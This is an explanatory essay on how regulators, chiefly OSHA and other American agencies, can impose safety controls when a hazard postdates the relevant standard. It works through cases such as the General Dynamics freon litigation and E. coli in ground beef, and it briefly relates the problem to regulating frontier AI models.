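# When regulators can impose new safety controls under standards older than the hazard

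## Old standards, new hazards and the ways a regulator can act

Safety standards are published requirements for things that can hurt people, such as buildings, machines, chemicals, medicines and reactors. Sometimes a danger comes to light that the writers of a standard didn't know about, or that didn't exist when they wrote it. The regulator, the public body that applies the standard, then has to decide whether its existing powers let it demand more protection now, or whether it must first make a new rule or ask the legislature for a new law. American courts and agencies have argued over this since at least the 1970s, mostly about workplaces and nuclear plants, and the same argument is now taking place over artificial intelligence.

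A hypothetical distributor runs a warehouse that meets every fire rule in force, with the right sprinklers, racks below the height limit and clear exits. It begins to store pallets of a new type of battery. Months later, a laboratory finds that one damaged cell can overheat its neighbours, that the pack then gives off flammable gas, and that a pallet can catch fire again hours after the sprinklers have put it out. The fire inspector wants gas detectors, wider gaps between racks and a cap on the number of batteries in the building. No rule mentions these measures, and the distributor refuses, citing its certificate.

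The case for imposing new controls depends a good deal on how the gap in the standard arose. If nobody knew that such batteries could burn this way, the distributor has a strong complaint against a fine for the past, but a weaker one against having to do better from now on. If the committee that wrote the rules knew of the danger and judged it too small to deserve a clause, an inspector who now insists on detectors is overruling that judgement, possibly one made after public comment. That is a bigger step than adding a rule where the committee made no decision. If the battery did not exist when the committee sat, the old rule may not apply to it, and so may neither help the inspector nor shield the distributor. OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, makes nearly the same distinctions. It counts a risk as new if a new technology or process caused it, or if changed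 perceptions or new scientific knowledge turn a long-standing issue into a risk.

Real fire codes have faced a similar problem, and their history mixes the three. According to the National Fire Sprinkler Association's 2024 summary, *Current Protection Standards for Lithium-Ion Batteries*, the main American sprinkler standard did not cover lithium-ion batteries at all. The association thought batteries in bulk storage were much less dangerous than large installed battery systems, because warehouses lack most of the triggers of thermal runaway (the self-heating that makes a cell burn), but it still called the hazard considerable. An engineering firm writing in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Tackling Fire Code Requirements for Storage of Batteries in Warehouses* notes that the drafters of model codes had historically paid more attention to battery systems than to batteries stored as goods.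 The 2027 edition of the International Fire Code, a widely used model code, closes part of the gap with new protocols for high-density storage, which its publisher, the ICC, describes in its *Early Release Guide 2027 International Fire Code Battery Safety Provisions*.

### Hazard, risk and hazard assessment

The law often depends on the difference between a hazard and a risk, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from a professional body for safety staff, uses the example of a wet floor. The water is a hazard because someone could slip on it, and the risk is how likely a slip is and how badly it would hurt someone. Roping off the floor lowers the risk but leaves the hazard, while mopping up the water removes both. In the warehouse, the hazard is the battery's ability to heat itself until it burns. The risk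 depends on how many batteries are stored together, how fully charged they are and who works near them, so a battery that poses little risk on a shop shelf can pose a serious one on a full rack.

A hazard assessment is a documented study of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Someone then uses it to choose controls, meaning any safeguard from a sprinkler to a shutdown. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives employers a plain version in *Steps needed to manage risk*. The employer looks for hazards, including those of non-routine work such as maintenance. For each one, it decides who might be harmed and how, what it already does about the hazard, what more it needs to do, who will do it and by when. A firm with five or more employees must write down the hazards, the people at risk and the controls. It must also check that the controls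 work, and should review them when its processes, substances or equipment change. Bringing in the new batteries would be such a change, even though no fire rule mentions them.

Some American codes require more. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Designing for safe lithium-ion battery storage and emerging fire codes* describes a requirement in NFPA 855, a standard for battery installations, that a registered design professional with fire expertise write an analysis of whether gas from overheating cells could explode. Such a duty can reveal a new hazard under an old rule, because the engineer has to study what is in the building, whether or not the committee that wrote the rule anticipated it.

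Finding a hazard does not by itself entitle a regulator to act. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces American workplace standards, that cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had evidence that benzene causes leukaemia, and it reasoned that since nobody had established a safe level, the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Court required a finding that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the tribunal that hears employers' challenges to OSHA, later applied the same reasoning in *Kastalon, Inc. and Conap, Inc*, a decision about MOCA, a chemical used to make polyurethane. MOCA had caused cancer in rats, mice and beagles, and the Commission agreed that there was reason to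 suspect it of causing cancer in people. It still threw out the citations, because OSHA had not shown that the amounts reaching workers at these two plants posed a significant risk. The Commission described this as a failure to prove a "hazard", so in American workplace law the word implies some degree of risk.

### The kinds of requirement, and how each ages

A *specific standard* states the measure or limit for a named hazard. *Breach of Faith* (Breger and Sapper, 2024), a law review article on OSHA's rules, gives the example of an order to put fibreglass panels fifty millimetres thick around noisy machines. The employer knows what to do, and an inspector can check compliance with a tape measure. But such rules date quickly, as OSHA conceded in 1976.

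OSHA's limits on chemicals in workplace air have become outdated in two ways: some are too lax, and many chemicals have no limit at all. Most of the limits came from values that a private association of industrial hygienists published in 1968. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a request for public comment, OSHA conceded that it had updated few of them since 1971. They covered only about 470 substances, while the European Chemicals Agency's database held 10,203. OSHA now prints stricter limits from other bodies beside its own and recommends that employers consider them, but its old limits remain the mandatory ones.

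A *performance standard* sets a result and leaves the method open. Breger and Sapper's example is a rule that noise at the employee's ear must not exceed ninety decibels, which doesn't need rewriting when better insulation or quieter machines become available. The boundary with specific standards is blurred, though, since OSHA's chemical limits also leave the method to the employer and their numbers still became outdated. A rule can avoid this problem by dropping the numbers. In 1938 American shellfish packers could not have their picking and packing buildings more than 100 yards apart; the modern rule, from 1977, requires "sufficient space" for sanitary work. That wording won't become obsolete, but the packer has to guess what it means. Breger and Sapper make this complaint about many of OSHA's performance standards, and it leads to the principle of fair notice, that no one may be penalised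 for breaking a requirement they could not have known about.

A *general duty* is an obligation to keep people safe that names no particular hazard or measure. In Britain, employers must do everything "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. In the United States, they must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024), OSHA must prove that a condition at work presented such a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that a feasible means existed to remove or materially reduce it. Since recognition depends on what the industry knows, the American duty covers more hazards as the industry learns of them, without any amendment.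 It is weakest when a hazard has only just been discovered, for example when one laboratory has published a result that the industry has not yet absorbed.

Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Applicability of standards*, an employer that complies with an OSHA standard also counts as complying with the general duty, but only for the conditions and practices the standard covers. If this regulation applied to the warehouse, the dispute would be over whether a sprinkler rule written with cardboard and furniture in mind "covers" a battery fire.

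A *licence condition* is a term attached to one holder's permission to do something, such as run a reactor or sell a medicine. Because the regulator writes it for that one case, it fits better at first than a general rule. It then ages with the plant or product, and a reactor may run for forty years.

*Guidance* is a regulator's published view of how to comply, and it is the easiest of the regulator's options to keep current. According to the introduction to OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation*, the agency revises its guidance from time to time as new information comes in, but the letters cannot create additional obligations for employers.

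### The routes open to a regulator

If the inspector or the agency decides that the batteries are too dangerous to leave alone, there are six ways to act. They differ in whom they bind and how soon they take effect.

The agency can make a *new rule*, which binds every firm of the kind it describes but is usually the slowest course. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), from the audit office of the US Congress, found that the standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years to develop, and more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed added procedure, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts. Courts can also strike down a finished rule. In 1989 OSHA tried to update its chemical limits in a single rule, lowering 212 and adding 164. Three years later a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not made detailed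 enough findings that each new limit would eliminate a significant risk and was feasible in every industry affected.

An *emergency rule* binds the same firms at once. According to a Congressional Research Service note, OSHA can issue one without the usual comment process if it finds that employees face grave danger, and the rule takes effect on publication and can last up to six months. OSHA has seldom used this power, and after the courts struck down its emergency rule on asbestos in 1983, it did not issue another until the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its emergency rule on vaccination and testing at large employers, on the ground that Congress had empowered OSHA to set workplace standards rather than "broad public health measures". When an agency lacks authority for a rule, a slower and more careful version would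 probably fail as well, and the legislature would have to act.

The agency can *reinterpret an old rule*. A new interpretation applies to everyone already subject to the rule and can take only as long as writing a letter. The rule's wording limits how far the agency can go. If a fire code requires sprinklers "suitable for the goods stored", an inspector can argue that batteries are goods and that the installed sprinklers are not suitable for them. If the code only specifies a sprinkler type for each rack height, it has no such wording to reinterpret, and a letter demanding gas detectors would be a new rule presented as an interpretation.

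A regulator can also *enforce a general duty* against one firm. The order binds only that firm, though its competitors will read the decision. According to OSHA (2003), the agency uses its general duty clause only where no standard applies to the hazard. OSHA can issue a citation quickly because it needs no rulemaking, but the resulting dispute can take very long to resolve. In the MOCA dispute, a court had struck down OSHA's 1974 standard for the chemical because the agency had not followed the required procedure. OSHA proposed the same standard again in 1975 but never finished it. From 1976 it cited employers under the general duty instead, asking for many of the measures in the failed standard. The alleged violations at Kastalon and Conap dated from late 1978 and early 1979, and the Commission ruled for the companies in the mid-1980s. The commissioners were openly troubled that OSHA seemed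 to be bypassing the rulemaking procedure, but they decided the case on the evidence.

If a firm holds a licence or product approval, the regulator can *reopen the approval* and change its terms. The change binds only that holder, or all holders of the same kind of approval if the regulator writes to each of them. How quickly the regulator can act depends on the statute, mainly on whether the change can take effect before the holder has had a hearing. Nuclear regulators call such a change to an approved plant a backfit and have a formal test for it.

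Last, the regulator can *order a halt*. In Britain, under HSE's *Types of notice*, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury may serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls it. The notice binds the person served, can take effect immediately, and stays in force during an appeal unless the employment tribunal suspends it. It is valid even if nobody has broken any law, so the age of the standards hardly matters. An improvement notice, which orders a firm to put something right, is far more limited. The inspector must believe that the firm is breaking a legal requirement, or has broken one and is likely to do so again. The firm gets at least 21 days to comply, an appeal suspends the notice, and the notice may not demand more than the law already does. For buildings, it generally may not go beyond the current building regulations. A British inspector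 could therefore find it easier to stop the storage of the batteries altogether than to order a gas detector, which is an odd result if the detector would have been enough.

### Four answers

There are four views on which of these routes a regulator should take when the standard is older than the hazard. The first is that it should use the general duty, since legislatures enacted it for dangers that no rule yet covers. The second is that it must make a new rule first, so that firms can comment beforehand and know what the law requires. The third, a middle view, is that it may impose a new control on an existing activity if the control passes a test set in advance, such as providing a substantial gain in safety at a justified cost. The fourth is that drafters should settle the matter from the start by writing standards that require firms or regulators to reassess the hazards at intervals or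 when something changes.

The question matters for AI because developers release successors to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, within months. A rulemaking as long as OSHA's average would outlast many generations of them. AI rules could also fall short in the same ways as the warehouse rules. A new model may have an ability that no earlier one had. The drafters of a rule may have known of a danger, such as help with computer attacks, but thought the models of the day too weak for it to matter. And a developer may not learn everything its own model can do until the public is using it, since testing before release samples only some of its abilities. Not all of the regulator's options carry over to AI. An inspector can clear a warehouse, but once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, a halt order served on that developer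 does not stop other people from running the copies they already have.

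## The case for using general safety duties

The warehouse distributor's one defence is that it obeyed every rule in force. Supporters of the general duty reply that obeying the rules was never its only obligation. They regard a specific standard as a minimum that covers the hazards an agency or committee had studied by a certain date. When a legislature also enacts a general duty, they argue, it makes the firm responsible for all other hazards.

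Regulators cannot write a rule for every deadly workplace hazard. David Michaels, who then ran OSHA, made this argument in ISHN's *OSHA to use general duty clause*, citing a Connecticut factory where corrosion had weakened the building and part of the roof had already collapsed. OSHA found 170 workers in danger of being crushed. It brought its case under the general duty clause, and the owner, Cascades Boxboard Group, settled for $191,000. It would be unreasonable to let a company leave a building in that condition until OSHA published a specific rule. Firms are also better placed than agencies to notice that a standard is failing, because their own workers fall ill and complain to their supervisors.

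If obeying a standard settled the whole of a firm's duty, an incomplete standard could leave workers worse off than no standard at all. If an agency had set no limit for a solvent, an employer would have to protect its workers from every recognised danger of using it. Once the agency limited the average exposure over a shift, the employer would only have to meet that limit. A careful agency might therefore delay publishing a standard until it covered every danger the agency could think of.

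Congress included the American clause partly on the advice of the National Safety Council. The council's president, Howard Pyle, complained to House and Senate subcommittees in 1969 that the bills before them contained no general duty, and both committees' reports mentioned his testimony the following year, according to the Safety+Health magazine article *OSHA's General Duty Clause*.

### Freon inside the tanks

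The leading American case, usually called *UAW v. General Dynamics*, concerned a solvent whose standard was incomplete in this way. General Dynamics built M-1 Abrams tanks in a government-owned plant near Detroit. Hydraulic oil leaked into the tanks during assembly, and workers cleaned it up with a type of freon, which evaporated quickly and was less toxic than other commercial solvents. But its vapour was six and a half times heavier than air, so it settled in pits and hulls, where it could displace the oxygen and, at high concentrations, stop the heart. Workers might use a cupful on a small spill, but for a large one they poured gallons of it into the hull, let it evaporate or drain, and sometimes climbed in to vacuum up what was left.

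OSHA's standard limited a worker's average exposure over an eight-hour shift to 1,000 parts per million but set no limit for short exposures. A worker who spent just under five minutes in air containing 100,000 parts per million and the rest of the shift in clean air would have averaged 1,000. According to evidence in the case, people can die at concentrations above 100,000.

Four workers at the plant were harmed in thirteen months. In August 1982 vapour overcame a man in an assembly-line pit. OSHA cited the company under the general duty, and the company adopted procedures for entering confined spaces but left the tanks off its list of such spaces. The following March a worker became dizzy while driving a finished tank, and the company issued a bulletin telling workers to ventilate enclosed spaces or use no more than a pint of solvent. In July colleagues poured five gallons into a tank while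 a driver, Frederick Spearing, sat inside. He felt dizzy within about fifteen seconds, could not get out because the turning turret blocked his way, and lost consciousness. In September Charles Paling poured a few gallons into a tank, ran a blower for about 45 minutes while he worked outside, went back in and collapsed. He spent six days in hospital. A worker at another General Dynamics plant died from solvent fumes while OSHA was investigating.

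In November 1983 OSHA cited the company both for exceeding the freon limit and for breaching the general duty, and proposed penalties of $18,000. An administrative law judge, who hears such disputes first, took evidence for eighteen days and dismissed both charges. OSHA had not proved that anyone's exposure exceeded the limit. The company's only air test that summer had ended early when the pump failed, and nobody sent the sample to a laboratory until December. The judge thought the evidence on the general duty was irrelevant because a specific standard already governed freon.

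The union and the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA, appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and won. Judge Buckley (1987), in *International Union v. General Dynamics Land Systems Division*, began with the statute's wording. Congress had imposed two duties in separate clauses, a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards and a duty to obey OSHA's standards. It had given OSHA the power to write standards, but not to use them to release employers from the general duty. OSHA's regulation treating compliance with a standard as compliance with the general duty could not change that, and Buckley suggested reading it only as a ban on punishing an employer twice for the same thing.

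Buckley then explained how the two duties fit together. He called scienter, the legal term for guilty knowledge, "the key". An employer who knows that a standard will not protect workers against a hazard must do more, "no matter how faithfully he observes that standard". An employer who does not know this may rely on the standard, and obeying it satisfies the general duty for the hazard it was meant to address.

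The court also ruled on the narrower ground that the freon standard did not address the hazard. The standard limited exposure accumulated over a shift, but the citation concerned sudden exposure in a confined space. OSHRC, the tribunal that hears these cases, had accepted a similar distinction in 1983, when a grain company argued that it complied with the limits on air contaminants. Its employees were entering railway cars that might contain pesticide fumes, and some tested the air by sniffing it. OSHRC held that failing to test the air before entry was a separate matter from exceeding the limits.

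The difference between the two grounds matters for newly recognised hazards. On the narrow ground, a regulator must show that the old standard addressed something else. On the broad ground, it may demand more even if the standard addressed this hazard but set the wrong level, provided that the employer knew the standard was inadequate. The narrow ground was enough to decide the appeal, so a later court could treat the broad one as non-binding comment. The government defended the decision on both grounds in the Department of Justice's *General Dynamics Land Systems, Inc. v. International Union* (1987), a brief urging the Supreme Court not to take the case. The Court declined to hear it. Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* (2015) gives the broad version as the law, and adds that the employer must prove either that the standard was adequate or that it did not know the standard was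 inadequate.

The D.C. Circuit sent the case back for findings on whether the hazard existed and whether General Dynamics knew that obeying the freon limit left its workers in danger. The same administrative law judge dismissed the charge again, this time because OSHA had wrongly described workers as "required" to enter the tanks immediately after pouring, and because in his view a tank was not a confined space. OSHRC's full commission reversed him in September 1991 in *Secretary of Labor v. General Dynamics Land System Division, Inc*.

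The commissioners thought the citation accurate enough for the company to know what it had to answer. They spent much longer on the definition of a confined space. Several published definitions covered open-topped spaces only if they were more than four feet deep, and excluded places meant for continuous occupancy. The commissioners found nothing "magical" about four feet. They counted a finished tank as confined because it had little natural ventilation, it was hard to get out of, and workers went in only for particular jobs. Tanks still without turrets came only to a person's waist, and OSHA lost on those.

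The company also objected that OSHA and the union had inspected the plant without listing the tanks as confined spaces, and that an inspector had watched workers use as much as 14 gallons of freon in a tank without issuing a citation. The commission held that an employer can't rely on OSHA's earlier failure to cite. This suggests that a regulator that has tolerated a practice may later object to it, at least when the employer has its own evidence of harm.

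OSHA had an easy case on the remedy. The company already had entry procedures for other parts of the plant and could have applied them to the tanks, above all by testing the air. It could also have used soap and water, which took more time and effort but which it later adopted. The commission upheld the citation but found that the breach was not wilful, because the company had made serious but badly executed efforts to protect people. It set the penalty at $900, compared with the $9,000 OSHA had proposed for this charge.

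By then almost eight years had passed since the citation. According to the union, the company had stopped using the solvent in November 1983, about two weeks before OSHA issued the citation. So the litigation settled an important point of law but did little for the people in the tanks. OSHA circulated a draft rule on confined spaces in January 1984 but did not make it final until 1993. For those nine years the general duty was the main federal protection for most factory workers entering such spaces. Its supporters say it exists to protect workers when no specific rule does.

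### What OSHA must prove

To win a case under the clause, OSHA must establish four things:

1. A condition or activity at the workplace presented a hazard to employees.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was already killing or seriously injuring people, or was likely to.
4. Some feasible measure would have removed the hazard or made it materially smaller.

The regulator must also show that the employer knew of the physical condition, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The employer need not have known that the condition was illegal.

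According to the Congressional Research Service, a condition can satisfy the first element without a significant chance of injuring anyone, so long as an injury would not take a "freakish or utterly implausible" set of circumstances. This is hard to reconcile with the MOCA decision, in which OSHRC dismissed the charges because OSHA had not shown a significant risk at the amounts reaching the workers. One possible explanation is that OSHA need not prove an injury is likely when everyone agrees that the condition can cause one, but must prove that a substance can injure people at the amount in question when that is in doubt. If so, the element is hardest to prove for the most recently discovered hazards, because the evidence on them often leaves that doubt unresolved. An animal study, for example, rarely establishes what a small dose does to a person.

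A later section covers how OSHA proves recognition. The third element concerns how serious the injury would be if it happened. In a nursing home case, OSHRC accepted that employees were unlikely to catch hepatitis B and that most people who catch it recover. It still found the element satisfied because a small percentage die or never fully recover.

Under the fourth element, OSHA must name a remedy and show that it would work. The employer can reply that the remedy costs too much or creates a worse danger. OSHA once proposed that Cargill, an agricultural company, extend the casings of a grain conveyor through the roof so that a dust explosion would vent outdoors. Cargill showed that the work would cut through the beams holding up the roof, and OSHRC rejected the remedy. In the warehouse, an inspector who wanted gas detectors would need evidence that an alarm comes early enough to help, which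 may take longer to find than the hazard did.

### Adding a control at one mine

Inspectors of American underground coal mines have a power that avoids some of these difficulties. Under a provision that Congress passed in 1969 and kept in the Mine Act of 1977, an inspector may require any safeguards they judge adequate to minimise hazards in moving people and materials. The inspector gives the mine operator a written notice that describes the safeguard and sets a date for providing it. After that date, failing to provide the safeguard is an offence, much like breaking a published rule. Because the notice comes before any penalty, an operator has less reason to complain about a lack of fair notice than an employer cited under a general duty.

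The 1992 decision *Secretary of Labor v. Southern Ohio Coal Company* (Ezel's online copy) shows how far this power extends. In 1975 an inspector at the Martinka No. 1 mine found 400 feet of track without shelter holes, the recesses where miners can get out of the way of a train. He issued a notice requiring shelter holes every 105 feet along all the mine's haulage tracks, a spacing he took from criteria the government had published to guide inspectors. In 1988 another inspector found a 170-foot stretch without one and issued an order against the company.

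The company's managers said that mine inspectors used to accept small manholes in a wall as a substitute. When the agency stopped accepting them, the company had to blast about 30 new holes out of solid coal, and it had started with the busiest tracks. In effect, the managers were complaining that the regulator had tightened an old requirement without rewriting it.

The company won at first on a different point. The second inspector testified that all 21 of the track mines he had inspected had the same notice, and that he couldn't remember a mine with track haulage that lacked one. An administrative law judge ruled the notice invalid because it had nothing to do with conditions peculiar to Martinka. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears appeals in mining cases, disagreed. It held that the inspector must have looked at the specific conditions at the mine and found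 an actual transport hazard that no mandatory standard covered, though the hazard need not be unique to that mine. An inspector may not copy a notice by rote from one mine to the next. The government has to prove that the inspector made this judgement, although the wording of an old notice may be proof enough. The commission sent the case back for the judge to apply this test.

The commission also kept its earlier view that a power this broad should be read more narrowly than an ordinary rule. A notice must identify the nature of the hazard and what the operator has to do about it.

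These limits don't remove the main objection, that inspectors who issue the same notice at every mine have in practice made a national rule without asking for comments. The commissioners shared some of this concern. They ended their decision by strongly suggesting that the government write proper transport standards, because notices issued mine by mine might not protect every miner. They observed that transport was a major cause of deaths underground and that the government had rarely made rules about it. Because notices were easy to issue, the government may have felt less pressure to make rules.

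A related power has been criticised for similar reasons. Coal mine operators must submit roof control and ventilation plans to the district manager of the Mine Safety and Health Administration, who could require measures that were not in the regulations before approving them. In July 2025 the agency proposed to remove this authority, arguing that it let an individual official make law without public comment. Courts had already warned the agency to use standards, not ventilation plans, for requirements meant to apply everywhere. The 1992 commission thought safeguard notices were different because Congress had written detailed standards on ventilation but few on transport, leaving inspectors more to fill in.

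### Bacteria in ground beef

Food inspectors have tested how far an old general prohibition can cover a new danger. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, which dates from 1907, forbids the sale of adulterated meat, including meat containing a substance that may make it injurious to health. If the substance is naturally present rather than added, the test is whether the amount would ordinarily make the meat injurious. For decades the US Department of Agriculture did not count bacteria on raw meat as adulteration, reasoning that cooking kills them. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit accepted this view for Salmonella.

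Scientists first linked the *E. coli* strain O157:H7 to human illness in 1982. In early 1993, undercooked hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. In September 1994 Michael Taylor, head of the US Department of Agriculture's inspection service, announced that it would treat raw ground beef containing the strain as adulterated unless further processing destroyed the bacteria. The service began sampling beef from plants and shops a few weeks later, without having proposed a rule or invited public comment.

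Trade groups asked a federal court in Texas to stop the sampling. In *Texas Food Industry Association v. Espy*, decided that December, the judge refused. He held that the inspection service had interpreted existing law, not made new law, so it did not need to use the notice-and-comment procedure. He also found the interpretation sound, because many Americans consider ground beef properly cooked when it is rare or medium, and this strain can survive in such meat and cause serious illness or death. The argument that cooking makes the meat safe, which had protected producers in the case of Salmonella, therefore failed. The decision has limited authority because it was one trial judge's refusal of a preliminary injunction and binds no other court. But the policy has lasted, and the department extended it to six more strains from 2012.

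The courts considered Salmonella again in *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), and this time the department lost. In 1996, after full notice and comment, it had issued a rule limiting how often Salmonella could turn up in a plant's products. A ground beef plant failed if more than five of 53 samples tested positive. Supreme Beef, a Texas company, failed repeatedly, with 47 per cent of samples positive in the first round. When the department moved to withdraw its inspectors, without whom a plant cannot operate, the company sued.

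The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, struck down the limit as it applied to Supreme Beef. The department accepted that ordinary cooking kills Salmonella, so it could not argue that the bacteria alone made the meat adulterated. It relied instead on another part of the definition, which covers meat prepared in insanitary conditions that may have made it harmful. The court replied that the samples did not measure conditions in the plant. Supreme Beef bought its meat from slaughterhouses, and the Salmonella could have arrived with it, so a clean plant might fail the test.

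The department had therefore followed the longer procedure for the requirement that failed and skipped it for the one that survived. The courts decided the cases on whether the hazard fitted the words of the old statute, so more public comment would not have helped the department in *Supreme Beef*. *E. coli* O157:H7 fitted them once the department could show how people actually cook hamburgers. A regulator relying on an older general prohibition needs similar evidence of how the harm happens.

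### Where the duty stops

However strong the evidence of a hazard, the American workplace clause only obliges an employer to protect its own employees. At the battery warehouse, OSHA could use it to protect the people stacking the pallets but not those living downwind. The clause does not cover the self-employed or, generally, people who work for federal, state or local government. OSHA also cannot use it where another federal agency already regulates the same working conditions.

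The word "hazard" limits what the general duty clause covers. American Cyanamid gave women in a department with lead in the air a choice between surgical sterilisation and transfer or dismissal. In a 1984 decision summarised in Environmental Law Reporter's *Oil, Chem., & Atomic Workers Int'l Union v. American Cyanamid Co* (1984), the D.C. Circuit held that this policy was not a "hazard" under the clause.

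OSHA itself proposed a further limit on 1 July 2025. *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) draws on a dissent by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, in a case about SeaWorld. OSHA had cited the company for letting trainers perform in close contact with killer whales, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld the citation, which meant SeaWorld had to use barriers or keep trainers a minimum distance from the whales. Kavanaugh objected that Congress could not have meant a vague clause to let OSHA remake sports and entertainment, for example by banning punt returns in American football.

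Under the proposed text, an employer would not have to remove a hazard that comes with an inherently risky activity if that activity is central to a professional or performing job and the only way to remove the hazard is to ban the activity or change its basic nature. The employer must also have made reasonable efforts to control the danger in ways that leave the activity intact. OSHA estimated that the change would affect only about 1,500 employees and 514 employers. It extended the comment period to 1 November 2025, and a copy of the notice on a compliance service's website, dated 22 July 2026, still described the change as a proposed rule.

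Commentators disagree about how much the change would matter. JD Supra's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* describes the proposal as narrow and says its critics misunderstand it. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on low- and middle-income workers, asked OSHA to withdraw it, and The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* presents it as an attempt to reverse the SeaWorld decision by regulation. The numbers support JD Supra's view that the proposal is narrow. But OSHA left the key terms undefined, and its list of sectors, which includes live entertainment, combat training and hazardous journalism, is explicitly open-ended.

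OSHA's reasoning also applies well beyond work with whales. It relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. General duties are written broadly, so almost any ambitious use of one is open to the same objection. *General Dynamics* gives the proposal's opponents a partial answer, since the court held there that OSHA could not use its standards to excuse employers from the clause. OSHA would presumably reply that it is interpreting the clause, not waiving it, and that it may choose whom to cite anyway.

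Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's view of its own powers. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit struck down that rule in July 2026. The court interpreted the statute without deferring to OSHA and read "illnesses" to mean physical ones. It refused to use the statute's general purpose of workplace safety to widen the specific power Congress had granted. The court did not rule on the general duty, and *General Dynamics* should still stand because Buckley found the statute clear and did not rely on deference. But an agency extending the clause to an unfamiliar kind of harm should expect less help from the courts than it would have had in 1987.

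### Why cases are hard to win

OSHA uses the general duty clause less than its breadth would suggest. Safety+Health, drawing on the agency's data, counted 3,816 citations under the clause in the 1979 fiscal year and 533 in 1982, after a change of president. The count was about 1,600 in 2010 and 900 in 2018, when these citations made up about 1.5 per cent of all violations. OSHA's general standard on fall protection alone accounted for 11.6 per cent. The figures don't include how many citations OSHA won, but Eric Conn, a lawyer who defends employers, told the magazine that employers beat general duty citations more often than citations under specific standards.

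The general duty clause has been particularly hard to apply to heat. In August 2012 a 60-year-old roofer died of complications from heat stroke, and OSHA cited his employer under the clause. OSHRC overturned the citation in 2019. The heat index that day had not reached the "caution" level on the National Weather Service's chart, and the commission held that OSHA had not shown either that the work was strenuous or that the men had spent a prolonged time in heat within the chart's warning levels. The chart had become a sort of unofficial standard, and OSHA lost because the day's heat index fell below it.

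Hazards that come in degrees raise the same difficulty. Brad Hammock, formerly OSHA's lead counsel for safety standards, gave the example of lifting, where it is not obvious whether the hazard begins with one lift of 40 pounds, one of 70, or ten of 20, or whether cutting a box from 50 pounds to 45 would materially reduce it. A specific standard settles such questions for every employer by setting a number. Under a general duty, OSHA has to argue for the number in each case. Richard Fairfax, who used to direct OSHA's enforcement programmes, said he had repeatedly reminded staff that they could not cite employers for breaching an industry guideline or an outside body's exposure limit. They may use such documents only as evidence that the industry recognises the hazard or that a remedy exists. If OSHA can't prove all four elements, it can still write to the employer suggesting improvements,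 but the employer is free to ignore them.

Fairfax defended the heavy burden of proof because it makes the agency prepare its case before accusing anyone. Conn objects that OSHA uses the general duty clause, a stopgap, as a substitute for making rules. In the MOCA case, the Secretary of Labor answered the same complaint by explaining that other rules had taken priority. OSHRC accepted that he could set his own timetable, but questioned whether that freedom could justify using the clause in place of a standard. Supporters of the clause answer that rulemaking takes longer than workers can wait. OSHA began revising its rule on walking and working surfaces in 1990 and finished in 2016. Both sides have a point about heat, which *OSHA Changes Over The Past Half-Century* (Mondaq, 2026) still listed among the hazards for which OSHA had no specific standard and relied on the general duty.

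## The case for requiring a new rule first

Employers who object to the general duty argue that an agency should decide in public how much protection a hazard requires and notify everyone the decision will bind before penalising those who fall short. If the agency has no legal power to make such a rule, they want it to ask the legislature for that power. They rarely argue that heat or solvent fumes are harmless.

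The Fifth Circuit set out the reasons for consulting first in *B & B Insulation, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1978). In August 1974 a crew was insulating a steam pipe about 23 feet above the ground at a lumber company. The foreman stood with a helper on a rack of pipes, pulling up steel wire from a coil on the ground. The wire touched an uninsulated power line and electrocuted him. The helper touched the foreman's body, received a shock and fell into a concrete ditch, fracturing his skull. Neither man wore a safety belt. OSHA cited their employer under a rule requiring "appropriate personal protective equipment" wherever employees faced hazardous conditions, and proposed a $90 penalty.

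The rule did not mention safety belts or pipe racks. Eleven people testified, and only the OSHA officer who had written the citation thought belts appropriate. He had no statistics on falls from pipe racks and had never cited anyone for this before. He believed employers had to guard against any fall, however unlikely, and the judges replied that this would mean safety belts on ordinary stairs. They refused to strike the rule down for vagueness, but they read it to require only measures that the industry's own knowledge and experience would clearly call for. The company won because it had done what other insulation firms did.

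The judges said that if the government wanted more safety than the industry customarily provided, it should write a standard. Employers would then know what they had to do, and all would bear the same burden. Experts from management and labor could contribute, the agency could weigh cost and technical obstacles, and more of the people affected could take part. The judges also pointed out that a contractor that reads a vague rule strictly and adds safety equipment to its bid may lose the job to one that reads it loosely.

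The court's test is awkward for newly recognised hazards. If a whole industry has overlooked a danger, its custom is to do nothing about it, so a vague rule interpreted according to that custom requires nothing. The judges acknowledged that in negligence law common practice does not settle what a careful person ought to do, but they thought a statute meant to prevent accidents should give clearer instructions. In this case, OSHA did have a clearer rule for the hazard that killed the foreman, a separate construction standard on work near live power lines. The company did not appeal its citation for breaking that standard.

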